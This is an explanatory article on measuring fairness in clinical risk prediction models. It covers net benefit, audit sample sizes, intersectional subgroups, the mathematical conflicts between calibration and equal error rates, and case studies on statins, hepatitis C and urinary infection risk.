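None of the measures so far takes into account how much good or harm a flag does. Net benefit does this by subtracting false positives from true positives, after weighting them by the threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of people

At a threshold of 10%, nine false positives cancel out one true positive. Group A's net benefit is (80 − 180/9) / 1,000, or 60 per 1,000 people, which is as good as finding 60 ill people with no false positives. Group B's is (180 − 240/9) / 1,000, or 153 per 1,000.

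Group B's net benefit is higher partly because a larger share of its members are ill. Flagging everybody would give a net benefit of 111 per 1,000 in group B and zero in group A. Compared with flagging everybody, the model adds 42 per 1,000 in group B and 60 in group A.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, identify a related problem. If nobody gets treatment, net benefit is zero in every group, although the lack of treatment does most harm where the disease is most common. They propose a version that includes the base rate:

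subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete cure). Suppose the ill people in the example are those who will develop diabetes, and flagged people join a programme that prevents 58% of cases. Subgroup net benefit rises from 0.90 to 0.93 in group A and from 0.80 to 0.89 in group B, so group B gains more from the model but is still worse off.

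Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used this measure to test models that predict diabetes within five years, with data on 477,558 UK Biobank participants. Without a model, subgroup net benefit is the number of people who would stay free of diabetes, which was 9,801 per 10,000 for White participants and 9,380 for Asian participants. A model that included ethnicity raised these figures to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap by 48. Referring a random 5% of people to the programme also narrowed the gap, by 25, even though it left both groups worse off because most of those referred would never have developed diabetes.

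The drawback of net benefit is that somebody has to choose the threshold and estimate how well the treatment works. Both could differ between groups, for instance if a drug has more side effects in older people.

### How many cases an audit needs

Hardt and colleagues defined their criteria as if the true rates were known, but an audit has to estimate them from a sample. Sensitivity depends only on the ill people in that sample. If n of them belong to the group and the true sensitivity is s, the 95% margin of error is approximately

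1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

A sample of 300 people with a base rate of 10% contains 30 cases. If the measured sensitivity is 80%, the margin of error is 14 percentage points either way, so the true sensitivity could easily be 70% or 90%.

| Ill people in the group | Margin at 80% sensitivity | People needed at a 10% base rate | People needed at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±14 points | 300 | 3,000 |
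| 100 | ±8 points | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 250 | ±5 points | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 10,000 | 100,000 |

False positive rates are usually more precise than false negative rates, because most people are healthy. With 270 healthy people, the margin of error for a false positive rate of 20% is about five percentage points.

A gap between two groups is less certain than either group's own figure. In the example, the ten-point gap in sensitivity has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 19 points. With 300 people in each group instead of 1,000, the interval would run from about −6 to 26 points, so the audit could not show that a gap existed. An auditor needs about 200 ill people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 80% and 90%.

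Small samples make gaps look larger than they are. The equalised odds difference cannot be negative, so chance differences in either direction increase it. If a model's true sensitivity is 80% in two groups and an audit includes 30 ill people from each, the measured sensitivities will differ by about eight percentage points on average.

### Testing many groups

An audit that compares enough groups will find some gaps by chance. Suppose a model works equally well for everyone, and an auditor tests for differences across 15 characteristics, such as sex, income and type of insurance. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%.

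The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 15 tests, each has to reach a p-value of 0.0033. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) used this correction when comparing a diabetes model's AUCs by sex, age and BMI. The correction makes false alarms rare but real gaps harder to detect.

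Roy and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an audit reports. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/15, the second with 0.05 × 2/15, and so on. The auditor then reports every gap up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05, the auditor reports three gaps with this method and one with Bonferroni.

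A statistically non-significant difference does not show that a model performs equally well across groups, since the sample may have been too small to detect a gap. A confidence interval is more informative because it shows the range of gaps consistent with the data.

### Combined groups

A model can perform equally well by sex and by race but still fail people in a particular combination of the two. Suppose an audit includes 100 ill people from each of four groups:

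| Sensitivity | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| White | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both races | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model misses 30% of ill Black women and only 10% of ill White women, but separate audits by sex and by race would find no gap.

Roy and colleagues cite a 2021 chest X-ray study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, which found the highest rates of missed disease in patients who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group, even when the overall AUC was above 0.90.

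Combining race, sex and age produces many small groups, which makes differences hard to measure. Two sexes, four racial groups and three age bands make 24 combinations. If 12% of 10,000 participants are Black, half of them are women and one in six of those women is 65 or over, the audit includes 100 older Black women. If 20% of them have the disease, sensitivity is estimated from only 20 people, and an estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend concentrating on combinations with known health inequalities.

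### Searching for poorly served groups

Auditors who choose the groups in advance may overlook the ones with the largest errors. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, developed a method called the unfairness tree, which searches for those groups in the data. In its basic form, it looks for differences in calibration:

1. For each characteristic, such as age, the program puts people in order and adds up predicted risk and actual cases as it moves along. If people under 60 account for 40% of all predicted risk but 50% of all cases, the gap at age 60 is ten points. The program records the largest gap for each characteristic.
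2. It shuffles the data 500 times to find how large a gap chance alone would produce.
3. If the strongest result is significant after a Bonferroni correction, the program divides people in two at the point with the largest gap.
4. It repeats the process within each part, up to five levels deep, until it finds no more significant differences.

Neher and Wolfson first tested the method on simulated data in which they knew the true risks. With 1,000 people and no real difference between groups, the method wrongly detected a difference in 4.8% of simulations, close to the intended 5%. They then inflated the risk scores of two overlapping groups, most of all for people who belonged to both. The table shows the effect on someone in both groups with a true risk of 20%.

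| Inflated risk score | Trials in which the tree found any difference | Trials in which it found the right combination |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 11% | 1% |
| 24% | 36% | 2% |
| 29% | 94% | 29% |

With 1,000 people, the method reliably detects a serious problem but usually fails to identify which combination of characteristics is responsible. Its results improve with larger samples.

Neher and Wolfson also applied it to 30,510 patients from a heart attack trial in the early 1990s. The six models they fitted to predict death within 30 days had similar AUCs, from 0.78 to 0.82. Age, sex, blood pressure and severity of heart failure repeatedly defined groups in which the models performed differently. One model underestimated risk for 5,013 patients who were treated outside the United States, had no earlier cardiovascular disease and had chest pain that took more than an hour to ease. Few auditors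 would have thought to check that combination. Most of the patterns reappeared in a separate fifth of the patients, especially when the researchers ignored groups of fewer than 50.

The tree detects only relative differences in calibration. If a model underestimated everyone's risk by 10%, the tree would find nothing. The gap sizes it reports are also exploratory estimates, because the program chose the groups for their large gaps. An auditor should measure those gaps again in new data.

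### An audit of a hepatitis C model

In *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model to find people who have or have had hepatitis C, a viral infection that can damage the liver. The model uses only sex, year of birth, race or ethnicity, income relative to the poverty line, and whether a person was born in the United States. They tested it on 20,762 NHANES participants, about 283 of whom had blood-test evidence of infection, and flagged the 20% with the highest scores.

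| Group | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 74.9% |
| Men | 83.5% |
| Women | 61.9% |
| Black | 92.9% |
| Hispanic | 61.5% |
| Asian or other | 54.2% |
| Born 1951–1970 | 91.4% |
| Born outside the United States | 23.8% |

The difference between men and women is too large to be due to chance. The published percentages are consistent with about 170 infected men and 113 infected women, which gives a gap of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 32).

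The sensitivity estimate for people born abroad is much less precise. They made up about 8% of infected participants in the whole dataset, so the test data probably included only about 20 of them. If the model detected 5 of 21 infections, the confidence interval would run from about 11% to 45%. The true sensitivity could be almost twice the measured value, which would still be far below the average.

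Sensitivity alone does not show that the model works best for Black people. Flagging every Black participant would have given a sensitivity of 100% for that group, so an auditor also needs the group's false positive rate. False alarms are common overall, since only 5.1% of the people the model flagged had evidence of infection.

How much these gaps matter depends on how a clinic uses the scores. US guidelines already recommend testing all adults, and Ding and colleagues intend the model only to help clinics decide whom to contact first. If a clinic tested only the people it contacted first, it would miss about three-quarters of infected people born abroad.

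### Choosing a measure for the intended use

When disease rates differ between groups, a clinical model generally cannot meet all fairness criteria at once, so auditors have to choose among them. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* narrows the choice by recommending that auditors use fairness measures only if they can relate them to the effects of the care that the model triggers.

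In screening, a positive result often leads to a cheap and safe follow-up test, so missed cases are the main concern and sensitivity is the natural measure to compare. Roy and colleagues also focus on missed cases in hospital warnings for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compare sensitivity at a fixed rate of alarms, because nurses who get too many false alarms start to ignore real ones.

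For treatment, calibration near the threshold matters more, since an error there leads to the wrong decision. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, show that the best threshold for a calibrated model depends only on the treatment's benefits and harms:

best threshold = harm to a healthy person / (harm to a healthy person + benefit to an ill person)

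If treatment does nine times as much good to an ill person as harm to a healthy one, the best risk threshold for treatment is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. That threshold applies to every group with the same benefits and harms, even if sensitivity and false positive rates differ. If side effects are twice as harmful in older people, their best threshold is 2 / (2 + 9), or 18%. Pfohl and colleagues assume that the labels are equally accurate in every group and that there is enough treatment for everyone above the threshold. When a false positive can lead to major surgery, auditors should also compare false positive rates and positive predictive values.

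The second of those assumptions fails when a programme has limited places. A place given to one patient is unavailable to another, so an auditor needs to know whether people with the same score are equally ill in every group. Obermeyer and colleagues made this comparison for the extra-care programme, and neither the AUC within each group nor sensitivity could have replaced it.

Even with accurate scores, a health service must decide who gets a limited number of scans. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined this choice for lung cancer, using data on 480,488 people and assuming that only 3% could be scanned. They varied the thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else, then compared the policies with the best trade-offs between benefit to that fifth and benefit to the whole population. Moving from the policy that was best for the whole population to the one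 that was best for the most deprived fifth raised that fifth's subgroup net benefit by 4.2 per 10,000 people and lowered overall net benefit by 0.8 per 10,000.

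## Why fairness measures conflict when disease rates differ

Fairness measures conflict for mathematical reasons, and adding more people to the training data does not remove the conflict. Researchers disagree about which measure should take priority.

### One equation links the measures

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, traced the conflict to one equation while studying COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as White defendants. The company replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both findings can be true because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended, and when rates differ, equal predictive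 values make some gap in the error rates unavoidable.

The same equation applies to disease. Here, N is the number of people in a group, p is the group's base rate, s is the model's sensitivity, and PPV is its positive predictive value.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | N × p × s | N × p × s × (1 − PPV) / PPV |
| Not flagged | N × p × (1 − s) | All other healthy people |
| Total | N × p | N × (1 − p) |

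The number of healthy people flagged follows from the definition of PPV. If 40% of flagged people are ill, there are 60 healthy people for every 40 ill ones, so we multiply the number of ill people flagged by 60/40. Dividing the result by the total number of healthy people gives Chouldechova's equation:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

The term p / (1 − p) is the odds of disease. At a base rate of 10% the odds are 1 to 9, and at 20% they are 1 to 4, which is 2.25 times as high. If two groups with these base rates have the same sensitivity and PPV, the false positive rate must be 2.25 times as high in the group with the higher base rate. The table shows what happens in groups of 1,000 people when any two of the three measures are equal.

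| Equal in both groups | Group A, base rate 10% | Group B, base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 80%, PPV 40% | 80 ill and 120 healthy people flagged: false positive rate 13% | 160 ill and 240 healthy people flagged: false positive rate 30% |
| Sensitivity 80%, false positive rate 20% | 80 ill and 180 healthy people flagged: PPV 31% | 160 ill and 160 healthy people flagged: PPV 50% |
| PPV 40%, false positive rate 10% | 60 ill and 90 healthy people flagged: sensitivity 60% | 53 ill and 80 healthy people flagged: sensitivity 27% |

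The last row would be hard to defend in medicine, because the model finds the smallest share of ill people in the group with the most disease. A model that flags some ill people can have all three measures equal in both groups only if the base rates are equal or it never flags a healthy person, which makes PPV 100% and the false positive rate zero in both groups.

### Why accurate risk scores have the same problem

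The conflict does not depend on where a clinic sets its threshold. Suppose a model gives each person one of three risk scores, and the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| Risk score | Group A: people | Group A: ill | Group B: people | Group B: ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 400 | 20 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 300 | 60 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 300 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |

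A clinic that flags everyone with a risk of 10% or more treats people with the same risk in the same way. Yet sensitivity is 60% in group A and 90% in group B, and the false positive rates are 16% and 52.5%. A larger share of group B is well above the threshold, so the clinic flags a larger share of both the ill and the healthy people in that group.

PPV is 30% in both groups only because half of the flagged people in each group have a 20% risk and half have a 40% risk. If three-quarters of those flagged in group B had a 40% risk, its PPV would be 35%. A well-calibrated score can therefore fail to give predictive parity, as Chouldechova points out.

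Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version of the result for scores. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Ill people have the same average score in both groups.
- Healthy people have the same average score in both groups.

The conditions on average scores are the counterparts of equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates. The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of ill people in it. In group A, for example, 800 × 5% + 100 × 20% + 100 × 40% = 100. Now let x be the average score of healthy people and y the average score of ill people, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Then

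Group A: 900x + 100y = 100

Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

Dividing the first equation by 100 and the second by 200 gives 9x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. Both hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, so every healthy person must score 0 and every ill person must score 1. Perfect prediction is therefore one exception to the theorem. The other is equal base rates, which make the two equations identical, so many values of x and y satisfy them. One solution is to give everyone the base rate as their score.

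In the example, the average score for ill people is 22% in group A and 30.5% in group B. For healthy people, it is 8.7% in group A and 17.4% in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the theorem applies to any way of assigning risks, including a doctor's judgement. They do not recommend giving up any particular condition.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a calibrated model can equalise one error rate across groups, such as the share of missed cases. But the result is no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions, so some patients would get deliberately less accurate estimates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that equal error rates conflict with even a weaker form of calibration.

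*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a way to partly avoid the conflict by separating the score from the decision. A clinic could show doctors calibrated risks and use a different rule, with equal error rates across groups, to decide whom to flag. But Chouldechova's equation still applies to the flags. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, a flagged patient would have a 31% chance of disease in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

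### Ordinary training favours calibration

*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) shows that training a model for accuracy, with no steps to make it fair, tends to produce calibrated scores. Suppose that members of group B with a score of 20% actually have a 30% risk, and that the predictors reveal who belongs to group B. Raising those people's scores would reduce the model's average error, so training will raise them. Making error rates more equal usually does not reduce the average error, so training does not tend to do it.

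They proved a limit on calibration error. If training minimises squared error, then

average calibration error ≤ 4 × √(excess error)

The excess error is the model's squared error minus that of the best possible prediction from the predictors and group membership. If the excess error is 0.0001, scores are wrong by at most four percentage points on average. The limit for a single group is higher if the group is small. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, it is 2 × √(0.0001 / 0.1), or 6.3 percentage points.

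For error rates, they proved the opposite kind of limit. Even with the best possible score, ill people in different groups will have different average scores, and so will healthy people. The average gap between a group and the whole population is at least

spread of base rates × share of variation in illness that the predictors leave unexplained

The spread is the average distance between each group's base rate and the overall rate. In the example, the overall rate is 15% and each group is five points away from it, so the spread is five points. The scores leave 85% of the variation in illness unexplained, so the gap is at least 4.3 points. Better predictors can lower this minimum, but data on more people cannot.

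Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt checked this with census records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. As the training data grew, calibration error by race fell towards zero, but the gap in average scores did not shrink. Calibration was only slightly worse when they removed race and gender from the predictors.

These results depend on a flexible model, plenty of data and predictors that roughly reveal a person's group. The Framingham diabetes model, which did not use race, met few of those conditions and was badly calibrated for both Black and White adults. Training also calibrates a model only to the labels in its data, which may contain errors.

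### How large the conflict is at real disease rates

Among adults without a diabetes diagnosis, about 3% of White adults and 6% of Asian adults had the disease in 2017–2020, according to the CDC. Suppose a screening model had a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of just under 10% in both groups, as the NHANES model did overall. Its positive predictive value would be about 19% for White adults and 32% for Asian adults.

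In *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation for a model that predicts whether colorectal cancer will return. The cancer returned within three years in 13.1% of non-White patients and 9.5% of White patients. They assumed a sensitivity of 92.7% and a false positive rate of 69.9% for everyone.

| | Non-White patients | White patients | Ratio | Difference |
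|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged patients whose cancer returns | 16.7% | 12.2% | 1.36 | 4.5 points |
| Share of unflagged patients whose cancer returns | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.42 | 1 point |

Both ratios are outside the range of 0.80 to 1.25 that Watson and colleagues use as an illustrative standard of fairness, but the differences in percentage points are small. An auditor could call the conflict serious based on the ratios or minor based on the differences. Watson and colleagues also found less conflict for common conditions with similar base rates. For example, if the base rates are 25% and 30%, and a model correctly classifies 75% of ill people and 75% of healthy people, the positive predictive values are 50% and 56%, and their ratio is within the range.

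Small gaps between groups may be acceptable, so it matters how much allowing them eases the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a score comes close to meeting all three of their conditions, either the base rates are close or the predictions are nearly perfect. Their proof does not establish how close is close enough. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of error rates and predictive values that are arithmetically possible. If each measure may differ by up to five percentage points between groups, many combinations exist even when base rates differ by almost 20 points. Rarer outcomes allow fewer combinations, so there are fewer with base rates of 10% and 20% than with 40% and 50%.

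For groups A and B, an accurate enough model could pass this test:

| | Group A, base rate 10% | Group B, base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 65% |

Every gap is five points or less, but a healthy person in group B is twice as likely to get a false positive as one in group A. A less accurate model would not keep every gap within five points. If the false positive rates were 15% and 20%, with the same sensitivities, the positive predictive values would be 37% and 48%, a gap of 11 points.

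Bell and colleagues also searched real datasets for sets of people whom a model could flag while keeping all three gaps small. In one dataset of 520 patients in Bangladesh, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had diabetes. Acceptable sets existed only if the model flagged between 5% and 10% of patients. The search required 30% of those flagged to be healthy, so a model could have found at most about 11% of the diabetes cases. Its sensitivity would have been similar for men and women because it would have been very low for both.

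The search also used the true outcomes to choose whom to flag. It shows that an acceptable set of people exists, but a real model would have to find such a set from the predictors alone.

### A test on the guidelines for statins

US guidelines recommend that doctors consider statins for patients whose ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or related death is above 7.5%, and high-intensity statins for those above 20%. In a 2022 study, Foryciarz and colleagues tested how two fairness methods affect these decisions. Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, summarises the study in *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022).

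They pooled six US heart cohorts, including ARIC and the Framingham offspring study. The 25,619 participants were 40 to 79 years old, had no history of heart attack or stroke, and were not taking statins when they joined. The researchers compared three versions of a logistic regression model:

- The ordinary version used race, sex and the usual clinical measurements, with no fairness adjustment.
- For group recalibration, they adjusted the ordinary scores separately for Black women, Black men, other women and other men, using a tenth of the participants.
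- For equalised odds, they retrained the model with a penalty for differences between these groups in false positive and false negative rates at the two thresholds.

They then measured the actual risk of people whose scores were exactly at each threshold.

| | Ordinary | Group recalibration | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Actual risk at a score of 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
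| Spread between groups in calibration error at 20% | 1.6 points | 3.8 points | 3.9 points |

The equalised odds version made error rates more similar. At the 7.5% threshold, the spread between the four groups' false positive rates fell from 9.4 percentage points to 5.4. But a doctor who followed the guidelines using its scores would consider statins for people whose actual risk was about 4%, and would not consider high-intensity treatment until the actual risk was about 44% (95% confidence interval 33% to 54%). Some patients would take a drug they did not need, and others would go without one that might have prevented a heart attack.

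Group recalibration had the opposite effect. It corrected the scores at the 7.5% threshold but widened the spread in false negative rates there from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. Roy and colleagues found a similar conflict in simulated patients, where recalibrating each group improved calibration but reduced the equalised odds difference in only 19 of 48 runs.

Recalibration also made some groups' scores worse at the 20% threshold. For Black men, the ordinary scores were 3.3 points too high and the recalibrated scores were 7.1 points too low, although both figures are imprecise. Foryciarz and colleagues suggest that the recalibration sample of 2,562 people included too few at high risk.

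Despite this damage, the AUC barely changed, from 0.827 for the ordinary version to 0.822 for equalised odds. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* reports that fairness adjustments changed the AUC by no more than 0.01 and concludes that they need not reduce accuracy, but the AUC would not reveal errors like those in the statin test.

Foryciarz and colleagues conclude that developers of models for these guidelines should prioritise calibration. The test is somewhat biased towards that conclusion because it is based on the assumption that the guidelines' thresholds are right for every group, so any method that distorts risk scores will do badly. The size of the distortion also depends on the penalty they used. Even so, it is the relevant test for a doctor who has to follow the guidelines, and the error at 20% is too large to dismiss.

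### The argument for calibration

A 7.5% threshold balances the benefits and side effects of a statin for someone whose risk really is 7.5%. If scores are too high in one group, its members start treatment at a lower true risk than everyone else. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that this is unfair because it leads to unjustified differences in treatment. Equalising false positive rates also leads to different treatment for people at the same risk, whether or not the groups' interests differ.

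In the three-score example, a clinic could equalise sensitivity by raising group B's threshold from 10% to 30%. This would lower sensitivity in group B from 90% to 60%, the same as in group A. But 300 people in group B with a 20% risk, 60 of whom are ill, would then no longer get a blood test, while people in group A with the same risk still would.

Error rates also depend on people whom the decision hardly affects. If 900 people with no risk of the disease joined group A, its false positive rate would fall from 16% to 8%, even though the clinic would treat every existing member as before. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this infra-marginality and concludes that a gap in error rates is often a poor guide to whether decisions are fair.

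Defenders of calibration accept that it is not enough. *Fairness in machine learning* says that people can complain about a calibrated model if it exposes them to more errors than necessary. In the example, the model misses 40% of ill people in group A, and a new predictor might find many of them. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt add that calibration is a suitable fairness standard only where we would expect ordinary training with enough data to be fair. Calibration offers no protection if the label itself is unjust, as when health costs were used to measure health needs.

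Treatment can also make a correct model appear to overestimate risk, as Neher and Wolfson note and the comparison of patients with and without statins suggested. Suppose 100 people each have a 20% risk without treatment, and their doctors prescribe a drug that prevents a quarter of cases. Only 15 become ill, so a score of 20% looks too high. If doctors treat group A this way but not group B, recalibrating to the observed outcomes would lower group A's scores to 15%, and some of its members might lose a treatment that was working.

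### The argument for equal error rates

Others argue that an ill person in group A has as strong a claim to a diagnosis as an ill person in group B, and that calibrated scores do not help someone whose illness the model misses. Kleinberg and colleagues give a similar reason for their condition on healthy people, which is that those in one group have done nothing to deserve higher scores than those in the other. *AI-driven healthcare*, a survey of the field, suggests that equal opportunity or equalised odds might take priority in diagnosing heart disease, to give everyone equal access to accurate treatment.

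The argument is strongest where a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm. Roy and colleagues cite evidence that in septic shock, each hour's delay in effective antibiotic treatment lowers survival by about 7.6% on average. They also discuss models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. Poor housing and lack of insurance make a return more likely, so when a model misses more cases among poor patients, help doesn't reach the people it was meant for.

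Base rates may result from injustice. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) discusses a bank whose algorithm correctly predicts that members of a minority are less likely to repay a loan, because discrimination has left them with lower incomes and less education. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because it is accurate, while others would call it biased because it deepens an unjust inequality.

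Muralidharan and colleagues argue that this disagreement is reasonable and that regulators and campaigners should not impose one side's view of justice on everyone. They would call an algorithm biased only if nobody could reasonably dispute that using it would wrongly cause or worsen an unjust inequality. This definition makes public accusations of bias harder to justify, but an inequality that falls outside it is not necessarily acceptable.

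In health care, the argument from injustice often supports calibration instead. A high COMPAS score can lead to a harsher penalty, so accurate predictions harm a group with a high recorded rate of reoffending. But a high diabetes risk score leads to a blood test, so if poverty has made diabetes more common in group B, calibrated scores help its members get the extra tests they need. Equalizing error rates could take those tests away, as it did for the 300 people in the example.

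A clinic could avoid that by finding more cases in group A. To raise group A's sensitivity from 60% to 90%, it would have to test about 600 of the 800 people with a 5% risk, 570 of them healthy. This might be worthwhile for a cheap blood test, but the same reasoning would support testing people in group B who have a 5% risk.

Error rates also depend on accurate labels. *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)*, which describes a model for choosing whom to screen for lung cancer, relies on equal opportunity but explicitly assumes that the data on Black and White participants are free of bias.

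### Judging by what happens to patients

A third view is that a fair model does patients in every group as much good as possible, and that calibration and error rates matter only as means to that end. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose two aims: the greatest benefit for the whole population and the greatest benefit for the worst-off group. When treatment is available for everyone above the threshold, a health service can pursue both aims by using whichever model works best in each group. The aims can conflict when places are limited, as in the lung cancer example.

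A model judged by outcomes often still needs to be calibrated, because a treatment threshold maximises benefit only if the predicted risks are accurate. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a finding by Pfohl and colleagues that building fairness criteria into training typically does not increase net benefit.

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more equal error rates improve outcomes, using UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in young children with a fever. If the risk is above 2%, UTICalc recommends collecting urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable for the child. The 2018 version used race as a predictor, and the 2022 version replaced it with the child's history of infection and the length of the fever.

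The newer version had significantly more equal sensitivity for Black children and other children. To test whether it left children better off, Anderson and colleagues built a decision tree covering the catheter, antibiotics, drug resistance and untreated infection, and gave each outcome a value from 0 to 1 based on its cost.

| | 2018 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the outcome | 0.9504 | 0.9499 |
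| Difference between Black and other children | −0.0151 | −0.0068 |
| Black children with a changed recommendation | – | 27 gained a catheter, 7 avoided one, 78 unchanged |
| Other children with a changed recommendation | – | 8 gained a catheter, 35 avoided one, 137 unchanged |

The average outcome was almost identical. Anderson and colleagues conclude that fairer predictions did not lead to fairer outcomes, but their evidence is weak. The difference between the groups fell by more than half, and a study of only 292 children could easily have missed a real improvement. The researchers report that the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.44), but they also give it as 0.0083 with a standard deviation of 0.0027, which would normally indicate a clear effect.

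The values in the tree are also open to dispute. Anderson and colleagues based them on what insurers and patients pay, so a child's pain counts only to the extent that it raises those payments. Someone who gave more weight to pain, or to the lasting harm of a missed infection, could judge the same predictions differently. When outcomes are measured, people disagree about how to value each outcome rather than which fairness measure to use, and doctors and patients can at least debate those values directly.

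## What a difference in error rates does and does not show

A model may miss more ill people in one group than in another because the model is faulty, because the data are faulty, or because the groups differ in a way that even the best possible model would reflect. The gap alone does not show which of these is the cause. The remedies differ, so an auditor needs to know the cause before recommending any of them.

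### Correct risk scores with unequal error rates

Two groups can have different error rates even when they have the same base rate and every risk score is right. Suppose groups C and D each have 1,000 members, of whom 100 are ill, and a model gives everyone their true risk. Risk varies little within group C and a lot within group D.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk members | 600 people at 6%, 36 ill | 800 people at 2%, 16 ill |
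| Higher-risk members | 400 people at 16%, 64 ill | 200 people at 42%, 84 ill |
| Sensitivity at a 10% threshold | 64% | 84% |
| False positive rate at a 10% threshold | 37% | 13% |
| Positive predictive value at a 10% threshold | 16% | 42% |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Group D looks better served on every measure. Most of its ill members have predicted risks far above the threshold, while many of group C's are just below it. Moving the threshold can reverse the gap. At 5%, the model flags everyone in group C, so sensitivity there is 100%, while in group D it is still 84%. At 20%, the model flags nobody in group C.

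A score is correct only relative to the model's predictors. As *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* explains, informative predictors move most people's risks towards 0 or 1, while weak ones leave them close to the group's average. The gap between groups C and D could therefore mean that the predictors are less informative for C.

Worse predictions can lower a false positive rate. If a clinic used a 20% threshold and replaced every score in group D with the group's average of 10%, the group's false positive rate would fall from 13% to zero, because the model would no longer flag anyone in it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* shows this with the COMPAS data. A model of violent reoffending had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for White defendants, although its AUC was about the same for both (0.76 and 0.75). The false positive rates became equal only when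 the researchers degraded the scores for Black defendants to an AUC of 0.57, barely better than chance.

Positive predictive values can also mislead. In the example, 16% of flagged people in group C are ill and 42% in group D, although the threshold is the same. Such differences can undermine the "outcome tests" that economists and lawyers use to look for discrimination. In these tests, if police searches of one group find contraband less often, that is treated as a sign that officers may be searching that group on weaker evidence. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a test that estimates each group's threshold and its spread of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the ordinary outcome test can give misleading results in practice.

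### Four ways in which groups can differ

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out which gaps to expect from the best possible model under different conditions. They distinguished four basic differences between groups, which can occur together.

| Name | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Example |
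|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of predictors | The risk of people with the same predictors | One group is older |
| Outcome shift | The risk of people with the same predictors | The mix of predictors | One group breathes more polluted air, which the data do not record |
| Label shift | The base rate | How ill people and healthy people appear in the data | A lung disease is more common in one group but looks the same on X-rays |
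| Presentation shift | How ill or healthy people appear in the data | The base rate | A disease causes different symptoms in one group |

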